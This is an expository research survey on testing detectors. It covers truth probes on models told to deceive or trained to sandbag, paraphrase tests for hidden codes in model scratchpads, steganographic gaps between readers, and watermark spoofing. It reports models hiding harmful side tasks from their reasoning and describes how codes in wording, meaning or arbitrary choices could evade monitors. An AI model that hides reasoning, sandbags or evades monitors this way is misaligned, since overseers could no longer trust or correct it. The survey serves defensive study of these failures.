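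The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on one topic, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

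However, success meant only an AUROC above 0.5. A guessing probe would pass each topic about half the time and, if the topics were independent, would pass at least four of the six about 34% of the time. It would have a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six, and the same chance of failing all six. The complete failure on Llama-2-7B is therefore more informative than the four passes on the middle models, because it suggests that the probes systematically got negated statements backwards.

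Haller and colleagues found that a new probe can separate true negated statements from false ones, and Bao and colleagues found that the probe for affirmative statements often cannot. In models where it cannot, the activations encode truth for both kinds of statement, but not along one shared direction.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two possible answers must assign one of them to every statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and used 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

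Conformal prediction gave the two-way probes a way to abstain. It uses labelled examples to work out which labels are plausible for a given score, and a statement counted as "neither" unless exactly one label was plausible. The probes still often labelled invented statements as true or false with confidence. A linear probe measures position along a single axis, and nothing in its training prevents a nonsensical statement from scoring far toward one end.

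Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built an alternative from three detectors, one each for true, false and neither, which use every token of a statement instead of only the last. It classified the statements better than the two-way probes and generalized better to subjects it had not been trained on. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, although CCS and most other truth probes are designed as if they were.

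The invented names almost certainly never appeared in the model's training data, so the detector for "neither" may respond to unfamiliar names rather than to a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by adding statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." These are not facts about the real world either, but the training data probably included text about the fiction they come from.

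Dies and colleagues placed 100 fictional or invented statements in a prompt and then asked 21 models whether ordinary true statements were true. As a placebo, they used 100 true statements on other subjects. The models often stopped agreeing with more than half of the true statements they had agreed with before, and invented statements generally had a larger effect than fictional ones. This complicates any test of a truth probe, because a probe whose reading changes when such statements are added to the prompt may be unreliable, or it may be correctly tracking a change in what the model treats as true.

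### Comparing a probe with the wording alone

A truth probe can score well because the wording gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a floor, which is the score of a classifier that sees only the text, as counts of short sequences of characters and words. The probe's result is then expressed as a share of the room above the floor:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

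The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, which Garg sets to 1 for published language model probes. With that ceiling, a probe that scores 0.97 covers 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.49, but none of it if the floor is 0.97.

Garg recalculated the results of several well-known studies in this way.

| What the probe predicts | Wording alone | Published probe |
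|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City (share of variance explained) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| A user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status (accuracy) | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Truth, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth, trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

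The probes for user attributes are very accurate but show almost nothing about the model's activations. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal the attribute, so a simple word count did about as well. Truth probes can have the same weakness. A text classifier scored between 0.97 and 0.99 when Garg trained and tested it on the same set of number comparisons.

Training and testing the probe on different topics rules out this rival explanation. Phrases that give away the answer when comparing numbers don't help judge whether a Spanish word has the stated English meaning, so the text classifier falls to chance while the probe stays at 0.97. This is a survival test of the kind described earlier, and the classifier's drop to chance shows that the change of topic was strong enough to break a method that relies on such phrases.

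The last row of the table is also evidence against the probe relying on association. In the training data, a city appears with its own country in both true affirmative statements and false negated ones, so association alone could not have separated true statements from false ones. The probe could still be detecting any feature that accompanies truth across all these subjects. Because the statements concern uncontroversial facts, a probe for "what most texts would say" would pass just as well as one for "what the model takes to be true".

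### Reading knowledge from a model that has been told to deceive

When a model gives a wrong answer on purpose, its output differs from what it knows, so deception is a good perturbation for testing whether a probe tracks the model's knowledge or its output. Burns and colleagues tried an early version of this test by starting prompts with a series of questions answered incorrectly. This had little effect on most of their models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was weak evidence that the probe was independent of the output, because only one model was misled, and only partly.

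Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, presents a much stronger case. The design comes from a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. For a multiple-choice question, the steps are:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each answer option.
2. On questions that the model answers correctly when it is honest, subtract the average activation of the wrong options from that of the correct option. The average of these differences is the recognition direction.
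3. On a new question, score each option by its position along that direction. The highest-scoring option is the one that the model is taken to recognise.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give deliberately wrong answers. A probe on their activations still picked out the correct option with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy. On questions the models could not answer correctly even when answering honestly, the probe's accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, closer to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

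Using more than two options matters because, with only two, anyone who knows that the model is lying can find the truth by reversing its answer. A probe on a two-option task scored 0.985, apparently by reading the output this way, but dropped to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on deceptive ones. With four options, a lie rules out only one, so reversing the output would be right at most a third of the time.

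Alternatively, the instruction itself may put the correct answer into the activations, because a model that has to avoid the right answer must first work out what it is. Dingeto's other experiments partly address this by testing models whose prompts contained no instruction to deceive. The probe scored 0.85 on a model trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present, and 0.93 on a model that other researchers had trained to hide its abilities unless given a password. Training may still have taught these models to work out the right answer first.

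Dingeto also tested whether the probe's reading disappears after unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove particular knowledge. The probe's accuracy on the affected questions fell from 0.85 to 0.39, compared with 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. However, this unlearning method disrupts the model's representations of the material, so it may have hidden the knowledge from the probe without erasing all of it. Dingeto accepts that a little further training can bring some of the knowledge back. The claims also cover only models not trained to evade the probe.

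These consistency results don't show whether the probe detects the model's own belief or its prediction of the answer an examiner would mark as correct, because the probe is trained on questions where the two are the same.

### Decodable, represented and used

Studies of probes often move between three conclusions that need different evidence.

| Conclusion | What it means | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
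| The information is decodable | A probe can recover the property from the activations | New examples, with a score well above that of the wording alone and of probes on a randomised model |
| The model represents it as such | The activations encode the property itself and not something that usually accompanies it | The same probe on cases where the property and each rival give different answers |
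| The model uses it | The output depends on what the probe detects | A change to the activations along the probe's direction, compared with changes of similar size along other directions |

Common misconceptions are a useful case for the second conclusion because what people often write differs from what is true. Farquhar and colleagues found that on such questions, unsupervised probes on Chinchilla had poor accuracy with a plain prompt and better accuracy after an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues saw the same effect on Mistral-7B, where the accuracy of CCS rose from 0.66 with a plain prompt to 0.76 when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith. Cluster normalisation made no difference.

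A probe trained on labels scored 0.81 with every prompt, so the truth was equally decodable each time. The prompt must therefore have changed which feature was prominent enough for the unsupervised probe to find. That feature may have been a character's knowledge rather than the model's own.

Researchers can also search directly for directions that respond to meaning and ignore wording. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, record how the activations change when they paraphrase a prompt and when they change its meaning. They then look for the direction v with the highest value of

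(variance along v when the meaning changes) / (variance along v under paraphrase).

A direction with variances of 9 and 0.5 would have a ratio of 18. A direction along which activations never change does not get a high ratio just for being stable, so this measure avoids the problem of the constant detector. It would not isolate truth, though, because replacing a sentence about cats with one about trains also changes the meaning. For a truth probe, the edits in the numerator would have to change whether the statement is true but keep its subject, for example by replacing the right country with a wrong one.

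Steering, or adding a direction to the activations while a model runs, provides evidence that the model uses that direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut statements off just before the decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is in", and steered the activations towards "true" or "false". They measured how much more this changed the log-probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending of the same length. On a common scale, the effect was 0.439 for their direction for "true" and 0.155 for a simple two-way probe.

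Another two-way probe had an effect of 0.411, almost as large as the best probe's, although it classified statements less accurately and transferred poorly to new subjects. A direction can therefore influence the output without reliably measuring truth. It may, for example, combine truth with other features that also affect the next word.

Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option and checked whether the model then chose that option. Gemma-2-9b did so 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that favours the option's letter in the output had no effect, so the recognition direction did not just push the model to write a particular letter.

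Steering shows that a model responds to an added direction, but not whether it normally depends on that direction. Researchers can test this dependence by removing the direction and checking whether the answers get worse. Dingeto tried this and could not establish that the direction was necessary. The model may have other ways to reach the same answer, in which case a probe along one direction could stop detecting the answer even though the model still represented and used it.

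## Paraphrasing as a test for hidden messages in model text

Reasoning models reason in a scratchpad before they answer. Developers read these scratchpads for signs of deception or other unwanted plans, but they would miss any reasoning hidden in the wording or layout of ordinary-looking text. Anthropic gives the example of a model that records one bit by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, and uses that bit later in its reasoning.

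A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a scratchpad but changes its wording and layout, so it should destroy a code like the one in Anthropic's example. If it would have destroyed any such code, and the model still solves problems just as well with the paraphrased reasoning, the model's performance probably didn't depend on one. Unchanged performance is then evidence against a hidden signal, whereas in the watermark and trigger tests, a reading that survived a well-chosen edit was evidence for one.

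### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025 Fabien Roger of Anthropic used this idea to look for hidden reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method is known as paraphrase-and-distil, because distilling means training one model to imitate the output of another:

1. Collect 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a maths problem correctly.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them, with instructions to standardise the style.
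3. Take the base model, which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it learned to reason in this way. Train one copy to imitate the original scratchpads and another to imitate the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new maths problems and compare how many they solve.

The two copies solved almost the same share of problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Roger repeated the comparison with weaker base models, which solved far fewer problems, but again it made little difference which scratchpads they had learned from.

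A simpler test would be to paraphrase the original model's reasoning while it is still working. Roger tried this briefly, but the interruptions seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing them, lowered its accuracy by 7%. Since this request was in effect a placebo perturbation, a drop in accuracy need not come from the loss of a hidden code. Training a new copy on complete paraphrases avoids the interruptions.

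Roger also trained copies to leave the scratchpad empty or to fill it by counting from 1 to 3,000. Both kinds did badly, so the successful copies were using the content of the reasoning and not just the extra computation that comes with writing more text.

The two main copies did differ slightly, and Roger sketched an upper limit on how much a code could have contributed. Suppose a code adds e percentage points to accuracy and paraphrasing removes a share s of that benefit. The gap between the copies is then g = s·e, so

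e = g/s.

Roger read the paraphrases and judged that they had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and reasoning. If so, a code could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 points of accuracy, whereas scratchpads as a whole improved accuracy by more than 50 points. But the 20% is a personal judgement, and the calculation assumes that a code loses usefulness in proportion to the damage. If a future model had a gap of 5 points, the same calculation would allow a code worth 25 points.

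Roger listed several other reasons for caution. A paraphraser may change the text in a reversible way, for example by swapping numbered and bulleted lists, which would leave the code intact. A copy trained on paraphrases might also do well by imitating methods that the original model first discovered with the help of a code. On the other hand, the paraphrases might be harder to imitate because their style is unusual, which would create a gap even without a code.

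Anthropic later applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, using 11,000 maths scratchpads. Claude Sonnet 4 did the paraphrasing, with new instructions that made it repeat long passages word for word less often. Anthropic tested the copies on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each question, and their results were very similar. It found the same for Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 scratchpads and an internal maths test. To save effort, Anthropic used scratchpads from unfinished versions of both models, assuming that a code would develop gradually and already be present by then.

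Anthropic concluded each time that most of the information the model uses from its scratchpad in maths is "likely human-understandable". For Mythos Preview, it added that a model that uses no hidden code may still not write down everything a monitor needs to know. Paraphrasing cannot reveal what a model leaves out. When Anthropic instructed models to carry out a harmful side task in secret, Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%.

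### Six planted codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing really destroys codes in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They sort codes into three classes by where the message is:

- **Formatting.** The message is in the layout or the characters, and the words stay the same.
- **Word choice.** The message is in the choice between expressions that mean the same thing.
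- **Meaning.** The message is in what the text says, such as which facts it includes and how favourably it presents them.

The test used an artificial set of loan applications in which the correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality. The researchers trained a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarise an application without naming the nationality and to make the decision from the summary alone. Judging by the finances would give the right decision only about 70% of the time. They then taught the model six codes for conveying nationality, two from each class. With each code, it made the right decision every time.

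The untrained version of the same model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each code, under two sets of instructions. The milder instructions, adapted from Roger's, were to keep every detail and standardise the style. The stronger ones were to disrupt every feature that might carry a code but preserve the meaning. The table shows how often the trained model still made the right decision with each of the two codes in a class.

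| Class of code | After the milder paraphrase | After the stronger paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Word choice | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The milder paraphraser left five of the six codes readable. The stronger one was much better at disrupting codes in formatting and word choice, but neither had much effect on codes in the meaning. Even a perfect paraphraser would fail to remove those, because paraphrasing preserves meaning.

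The 38% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the stronger paraphraser partly reversed this code instead of erasing it. Swapping the model's decisions would give the right answer 62% of the time. This partial reversal is a milder form of the reversible change that Roger warned about.

The stronger paraphraser also changed relevant content in 12% to 24% of sampled summaries, depending on the code, compared with about 3% overall for the milder one. These figures come from a language model's comparison of originals and paraphrases. The stronger paraphraser made exact sums vague, turned an annual expense into a monthly one, and changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half".

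To find out whether such changes mattered, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to a model trained on ordinary summaries. After the stronger paraphrase, the model's accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications that deserved rejection and rose from 71% to 74% on those that deserved approval, probably because the vaguer wording hid some of the bad financial news. A drop in performance after paraphrasing can therefore come from lost content even when the text never contained a code.

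These results show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't show how often it failed in Anthropic's tests. Anwar and colleagues planted clear codes by direct training, and a code that arose by itself might be noisier and easier to break. It is probably also easier to hide a code in the meaning of a loan summary than in the meaning of mathematical working. Their paraphraser was a much smaller model than Anthropic's, and they checked only whether the codes survived, without training new models on the paraphrases.

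### How much a null result is worth

A null result here means that the copies trained on originals and on paraphrases perform equally well, within some tolerance. Its value depends on three probabilities. Let n be the chance of a null result if there is no code, and m the chance if there is a useful code and the paraphraser destroys it. Let s be the chance that a code survives the paraphrase. If it does survive, both copies can learn it, and a null result is about as likely as if there were no code. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no code" is then

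n / (s·n + (1 − s)·m).

Suppose n is 0.95, m is 0.10, and the tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a code.

| Chance that a code survives | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Probability of a code afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 5.1 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.2 | 8.6% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

The fourth row would apply to the milder paraphraser if the model were equally likely to use any of the six planted codes and the code that was still readable 84% of the time counted as having survived. The null result would then hardly change the tester's belief. For a code carried by the text's meaning, the last row applies, and the null result doesn't change the tester's belief at all.

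A larger maths test doesn't solve this problem. It can bring n close to 1 and m close to 0, but it can't raise the ratio above 1/s, which is 1.2 if s is 5/6. Similarly, repeated readings from a detector that might be stuck could never raise the ratio above 1/c.

Even when the paraphraser works, m may be higher than 0.10, because the base model may be unable to learn the code from 10,000 examples. Neither copy would then use the code, so they would perform equally well. A tester could estimate both s and m by planting a known code in some scratchpads and running the whole experiment on them. A null result on those scratchpads would show that the method cannot detect that kind of code.

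### Comparing a reader who may know the code with one who does not

Anwar and colleagues propose a different test, which leaves the text alone and changes the reader. The Receiver is a model that may know the code. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both attempt a task with known answers, once with the suspect text and once without it. If accuracy is the measure of success, the benefit that each gets from the text is

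I = accuracy with the text − accuracy without the text.

The steganographic gap is how much more the text helps the Receiver:

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel).

Dividing by the Receiver's benefit gives the normalised gap,

1 − I(Sentinel) / I(Receiver).

It is 0 if the text helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the Receiver. In a test for hidden reasoning, the Receiver is the model that wrote the scratchpad. Both models have to answer immediately, so they can't replace the scratchpad with new reasoning.

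One experiment used a puzzle about tracking a coin through a series of flips. The researchers trained one model to reason with four codewords, a second with two of the same codewords, and a third with none. A scratchpad from the four-codeword model raised that model's accuracy by 52 points and the two-codeword model's by 37. With the two-codeword model as Sentinel, the normalised gap was therefore 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. With the no-codeword model as Sentinel, the gap was 0.92. When the Receiver and Sentinel were the same model, it was about 0.

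The size of the gap did not depend only on the number of unknown codewords. The gap was 0.29 when the two-codeword model read the four-codeword scratchpads and 0.70 when the third model read scratchpads from the two-codeword model, although each reader had two codewords to work out.

On the loan summaries, the Receiver was more accurate than the Sentinel for all six codes, by 27 to 52 points, including the two meaning-based codes, which both paraphrasers had left readable. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had planted the codes and trained the Receiver to read them.

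Part of the largest gap had a different cause. The Sentinel had learned from short summaries, but this code came with long, analytical ones. When the researchers asked the Sentinel to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, cutting the gap from 52 points to about 35.

### A code that anyone can read

If any capable reader can understand a code, the gap should not be positive. Anwar and colleagues tested this on another version of the loan task, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. The rewards led the model to write favourably about applicants of one nationality and unfavourably about those of another, while a penalty discouraged it from naming the nationality. The model then made about 90% of decisions correctly from its own summaries, so the tone must have conveyed useful information.

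The base model, acting as Sentinel, could use that information just as well. With the summaries, both models were right 88% of the time. The trained model gained 11 points from the summaries, while the base model, which started lower, gained about 22, so the normalised gap was −1.00. A negative gap therefore doesn't mean that the Sentinel understood the text better.

The summaries helped neither model name the applicant's nationality. The paper reports the gap for this task as 0, though the normalised formula would divide by zero.

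One of the six planted codes also relied on presenting the same facts favourably or unfavourably. For that code, the Sentinel was right only 72% of the time, and the gap was 28 points. The summaries and the Sentinels' preparation differed between the two experiments, so the results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that whether a code counts as hidden may depend on how the tester sets up the Sentinel.

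### Choosing the reader and the task

A gap can also appear because the Sentinel is less capable, even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels of increasing ability. If the gap persists with the best ones, a code is a more likely explanation. Letting a Sentinel reason for longer can also help. In the coin puzzle, the gap shrank as Sentinels reasoned for longer, and they decoded the codewords more often.

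The measured gap will be too large if poor instructions keep the Sentinel from using information it could have understood, and too small if they do the same to the Receiver. The formal definition compares the best performance that any reader of each kind could achieve, but a tester can only estimate this from the models and prompts they have tried.

The choice of task matters just as much. One experiment used a cipher that scrambled letters but left digits unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the task was solving maths problems, because the numbers were still readable, but it rose steeply with more scrambling when the task was detecting whether the scratchpad contained a remark about being tested.

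A hidden message unrelated to the task produces no gap. A watermark, for instance, doesn't help solve a maths problem, so this test would miss it even if a detector with the key flagged the text. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, there is a possible message unrelated to all their answers. The gap for that message is zero on every task in the list, although it would be positive on a task about the message itself. A test would also miss a message that is useful only when combined with something the Receiver learns later, if the test leaves that information out.

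The gap therefore measures whether hidden information helps with a particular task. Someone worried about a specific danger, such as a model passing on instructions for getting around a safety check, can choose a task to match, but the test cannot rule out every possible message.

### Hidden channels in activations

Older methods look for steganography by comparing suspect text with ordinary text. They can be expressed in terms of the gap too. Suppose half of a set of texts contain a hidden message and the task is to identify which. The Receiver always knows, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, a benefit of 1/2. The best possible Sentinel is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, a benefit of TV/2. Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if texts with and without messages have the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. The normalised gap is then

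1 − (TV/2) / (1/2) = 1 − TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0, the gap is at its maximum and no statistical test of the text alone can find the message. Even when TV is larger, a tester needs to know what ordinary text looks like. This is hard for scratchpads, because normal style varies between models and nobody can be sure which examples are free of codes.

The same problem arises with fine-tuned models. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret given in the prompt within otherwise normal replies. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's output, so a difference from the original model's output is not enough to show that a hidden channel exists. In most of their models, perplexity and the shift in token probabilities stayed within the range that heavy fine-tuning normally causes.

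Westphal and colleagues found more evidence in the activations, which they recorded at four layers while the models replied to 1,000 prompts. Each prompt had a different secret and a style that had not appeared in the fine-tuning. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict each hidden bit. At the final layer, the probes were 95% to 100% accurate in most of the fine-tuned models and only about 60% accurate in the originals. The probes did not distinguish fine-tuned models from originals for one of the encoding methods, and the difference was less clear when the researchers had retrained all of Ministral-8B's weights.

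Activations at the final layer largely determine the next token, so a probe that uses the code could be doing little more than reading the message from the output. A second kind of probe, which predicts a numerical representation of the secret without using the code, is more informative. It also did better on most of the fine-tuned models than on the originals, even in a version where nobody could have recovered the secret from the text. The fully retrained Ministral-8B was again the exception. In the version with the unrecoverable secret, the probes for individual bits detected the channel in only three of eight cases.

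These comparisons used the original models as the examples without a hidden signal. Harmless fine-tuning that teaches a model to pay attention to the secret, for example to repeat it when asked, might also make the secret easier for a probe to find. Anyone using such probes to screen models would also need to test the probes on harmlessly fine-tuned models.

### How hard it is to reason in secret

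The probability of a code before any test matters a great deal if a null result barely changes it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, provide evidence on this question by separating three abilities:

- **Steganographic messaging.** The model hides information it already has in ordinary-looking text.
- **Encoded reasoning.** The model works through a problem in a form that people can't read, without disguising it.
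- **Steganographic reasoning.** The model works through a problem inside text that seems to be about something else.

Earlier researchers had shown that models can develop hidden messages and encoded reasoning when training penalises them for what a monitor sees. But the scratchpads in Anthropic's tests looked like ordinary mathematics, so any code that helped the model reach its answers would have had to be steganographic, hidden within that mathematics.

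Schulz and colleagues tried to elicit all three abilities in models' visible answers. The hidden problem was a simple running calculation, and the model had to record each step in its answer to an unrelated question. They first gave frontier models instructions and worked examples. Several models could hide a given message accurately without looking suspicious when the code could fit any text, but none could use hidden text to reason. The models recorded the first few steps correctly and then did no better than chance, probably because they had worked out those steps internally instead of reading the hidden record.

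Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. Its steganographic reasoning was only 69% accurate after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then trained six models directly on correct examples, so the models did not have to discover the method themselves. The models learned steganographic reasoning in 6 of 11 combinations of model and task, taking between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as they took to learn messaging. One model needed 500 steps for messaging and 10,200 for steganographic reasoning. In the other five combinations, the models had not learned it when training stopped, in some cases after ten times as many steps as messaging had taken. Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because the model has to decode the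 last step, calculate the next one, encode it and write sensible text all at once, but they did not test this explanation directly.

Steganographic reasoning was much easier when the visible task was a packing puzzle. Solving this puzzle involves trying many arbitrary combinations of items, so the model can choose combinations that carry information without making its answer worse. Of the nine models tested, only GPT-5.5 succeeded from instructions and examples alone. It solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing any reasoning. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recorded the hidden steps perfectly after about 20 training steps. A larger model learned to use the code even when the rewards depended only on its final answer.

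To check whether successful models were using the hidden record, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in it and let the model continue. A model that had worked everything out internally should have returned to the correct values. After the first three or four steps, none did. Some carried the error forward, as expected if they were reading the record, while others produced values that fitted neither the correct nor the altered calculation. The researchers consider this good but not conclusive evidence, because an altered record is also unfamiliar to the model.

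These findings lower the prior probability that the maths scratchpads of current models contain a code. The unrelated questions in the reinforcement learning and direct training were also mostly maths problems, and models found it hard to learn hidden reasoning on them even when deliberately trained to. But the researchers lacked the resources for large reinforcement learning runs on frontier models, and within each kind of training only the more capable models succeeded. The packing puzzle also has realistic counterparts. Transcripts of AI agents writing software contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to them.

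## Opponents who fake a signal or its stability

Chance and detector bias both cause false readings, but neither adapts to the test. An opponent can. Somebody who knows that a tester trusts stable readings may have any of three aims:

- **Making an absent signal appear.** A forger produces text that a company's detector accepts, although the company's model didn't write it. This is known as spoofing.
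- **Making a false signal look stable.** The forger makes the false watermark strong enough to outlast the edits that a tester is likely to try.
- **Making a real signal look unstable.** Somebody who wants to disown a watermarked text edits it until the flag comes and goes with small changes, then blames the flag on chance.

The third aim also applies to backdoors. An attacker can make a trigger less reliable so that stability tests such as STRIP miss it, as *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) shows for image classifiers.

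### Passing as often as the real signal

Suppose a tester makes k perturbations and passes a text if the detector flags every version. Genuinely watermarked text passes with probability s_k and forged text with probability q_k. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of

s_k / q_k

in favour of a genuine watermark over a forged one. If the forger can match the real signal, q_k equals s_k and the ratio is 1, whatever the value of k. The same holds for a tester who studies the whole pattern of readings. If every pattern is as probable for forged text as for genuine text, no calculation on the readings can separate the two.

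Forged watermarks may pass the test more often than genuine ones. Genuine watermarks are weak in short or factual texts, but a forger can choose a text that allows a strong watermark. If 95% of forgeries and only 70% of genuine texts pass, the likelihood ratio of genuine to forged is 0.74, so a pass is slight evidence of forgery.

Usually the tester doesn't know whether there is an opponent at all. Let π be the share of unwatermarked suspect texts that somebody has forged, and b_k the probability that the other unwatermarked texts pass. The ratio for a genuine watermark against everything else is

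s_k / (π·q_k + (1 − π)·b_k).

If s_k is 90%, b_k is 1 in 1,000 and there are no forgers, the ratio is 900. If 2% of the unwatermarked texts are forgeries that pass as often as genuine texts, the ratio drops to 47. Further perturbations that cut b_k to 1 in a million raise it only to about 50, the ceiling set by 1/π. This ceiling is like the 1/c ceiling for a readout that may be stuck, but π depends on who would gain from a forgery. It is probably tiny for a cake recipe and much larger for a hateful text that could embarrass the company whose watermark it carries.

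### Secrets and costs

A tester can make faking harder by choosing the perturbations at random, in secret, after the opponent has submitted the input. Suppose a genuine signal survives 98% of a large pool of perturbations and a fake survives 80%. If the opponent knows which 20 the tester will use, they can prepare a fake that passes all of them. If the tester draws the 20 in secret after the submission, the fake passes with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and the genuine signal passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A genuine signal is then about 58 times as likely to pass as a fake.

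This advantage disappears if the fake survives the whole pool, and it shrinks if the opponent can keep trying. If each fake has a 1.2% chance of passing, an opponent who submits 100 different fakes has about a 69% chance that at least one passes. Restricting access to a detector, as Anthropic does in its preview, therefore makes both forgery and honest checks harder.

Secret edits don't help a tester who already has a watermark's key and every token's score, so protection against forgery has to come from keeping the key secret. The earlier proof that random edits add no evidence also applies to forged text, because the way a text is edited doesn't depend on who wrote it. Secret perturbations are useful when they produce a new observation, such as a classifier's response to an input it has not yet processed.

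An opponent who has neither the key nor any watermarked text can fool the detector no more often than its false positive rate. But anyone can collect watermarked text by using the model, and learn a little from each reply about which tokens the key makes more likely. The watermark's protection then depends on how much a forger has to learn. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a green-list watermark has 32,000 possible one-token contexts and about a billion two-token contexts, so a longer context generally gives a forger much more to learn. But a longer context also makes the watermark easier to remove, as the earlier editing examples showed.

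### Why robustness invites forgery

The easiest forgery, piggyback spoofing, requires no knowledge of the key. An attacker takes a watermarked text and changes a few words to reverse its meaning. The watermark survives because it is robust to small edits. If 5% of the tokens are new, a watermark with a one-token context keeps about 90% of its excess of green tokens, whatever the new words mean.

*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermarked text that praised a woman as a "problem-solver" with an "outstanding character". An altered version called her a "troublemaker" with a "questionable character", and the share of green words fell from 95% to 85%. If half the tokens would be green by chance, a 100-token text that is 85% green has a z-score of 7, far above the usual threshold of 4.

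Counting changed words can't separate harmful edits from harmless ones, because changing one word may reverse a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may replace most of the words. Ordinary watermarks can therefore survive a reversal of meaning better than a paraphrase.

Liu and colleagues designed a watermark whose green list depends on the meaning of the whole text:

1. Start with a finished text, which a person or a model may have written.
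2. A mapping model reads all of it and gives every token in the vocabulary a number. Tokens with positive numbers are green.
3. A language model paraphrases the text, with a boost for green tokens.
4. To check a suspect text, the detector runs the mapping model on that text and counts how many of its tokens are green on the resulting list.

A paraphrase should produce nearly the same list as the original, so the watermark remains. But reversing the meaning should change the list, so the old word choices no longer stand out.

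They trained the mapping model on sets of three texts: an original x, a paraphrase x⁺, and a version x⁻ with its sentiment reversed or hate speech inserted. The loss is

max(0, sim(x, x⁻) − sim(x, x⁺) + α),

where sim is the similarity between the mapping model's outputs for two texts and α is a margin. With a margin of 0.5, similarities of 0.9 for the paraphrase and 0.2 for the reversal give a loss of zero. If the reversal's similarity were 0.8, the loss would be 0.4, and training would push the two outputs apart.

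The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the texts from unwatermarked ones, using 200 news-style texts and a Llama model. A good result is high in the first two columns and at most 0.5 in the last two.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one-token context | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
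| PostMark (inserts chosen words) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Green list based on meaning | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Across two models and two datasets, the new watermark scored 0.67 to 0.81 on paraphrased text and 0.19 to 0.38 on spoofed text, where the other watermarks scored at least 0.90. A version that built each green list from the preceding words instead of the whole text did much worse when the attack changed only the second half.

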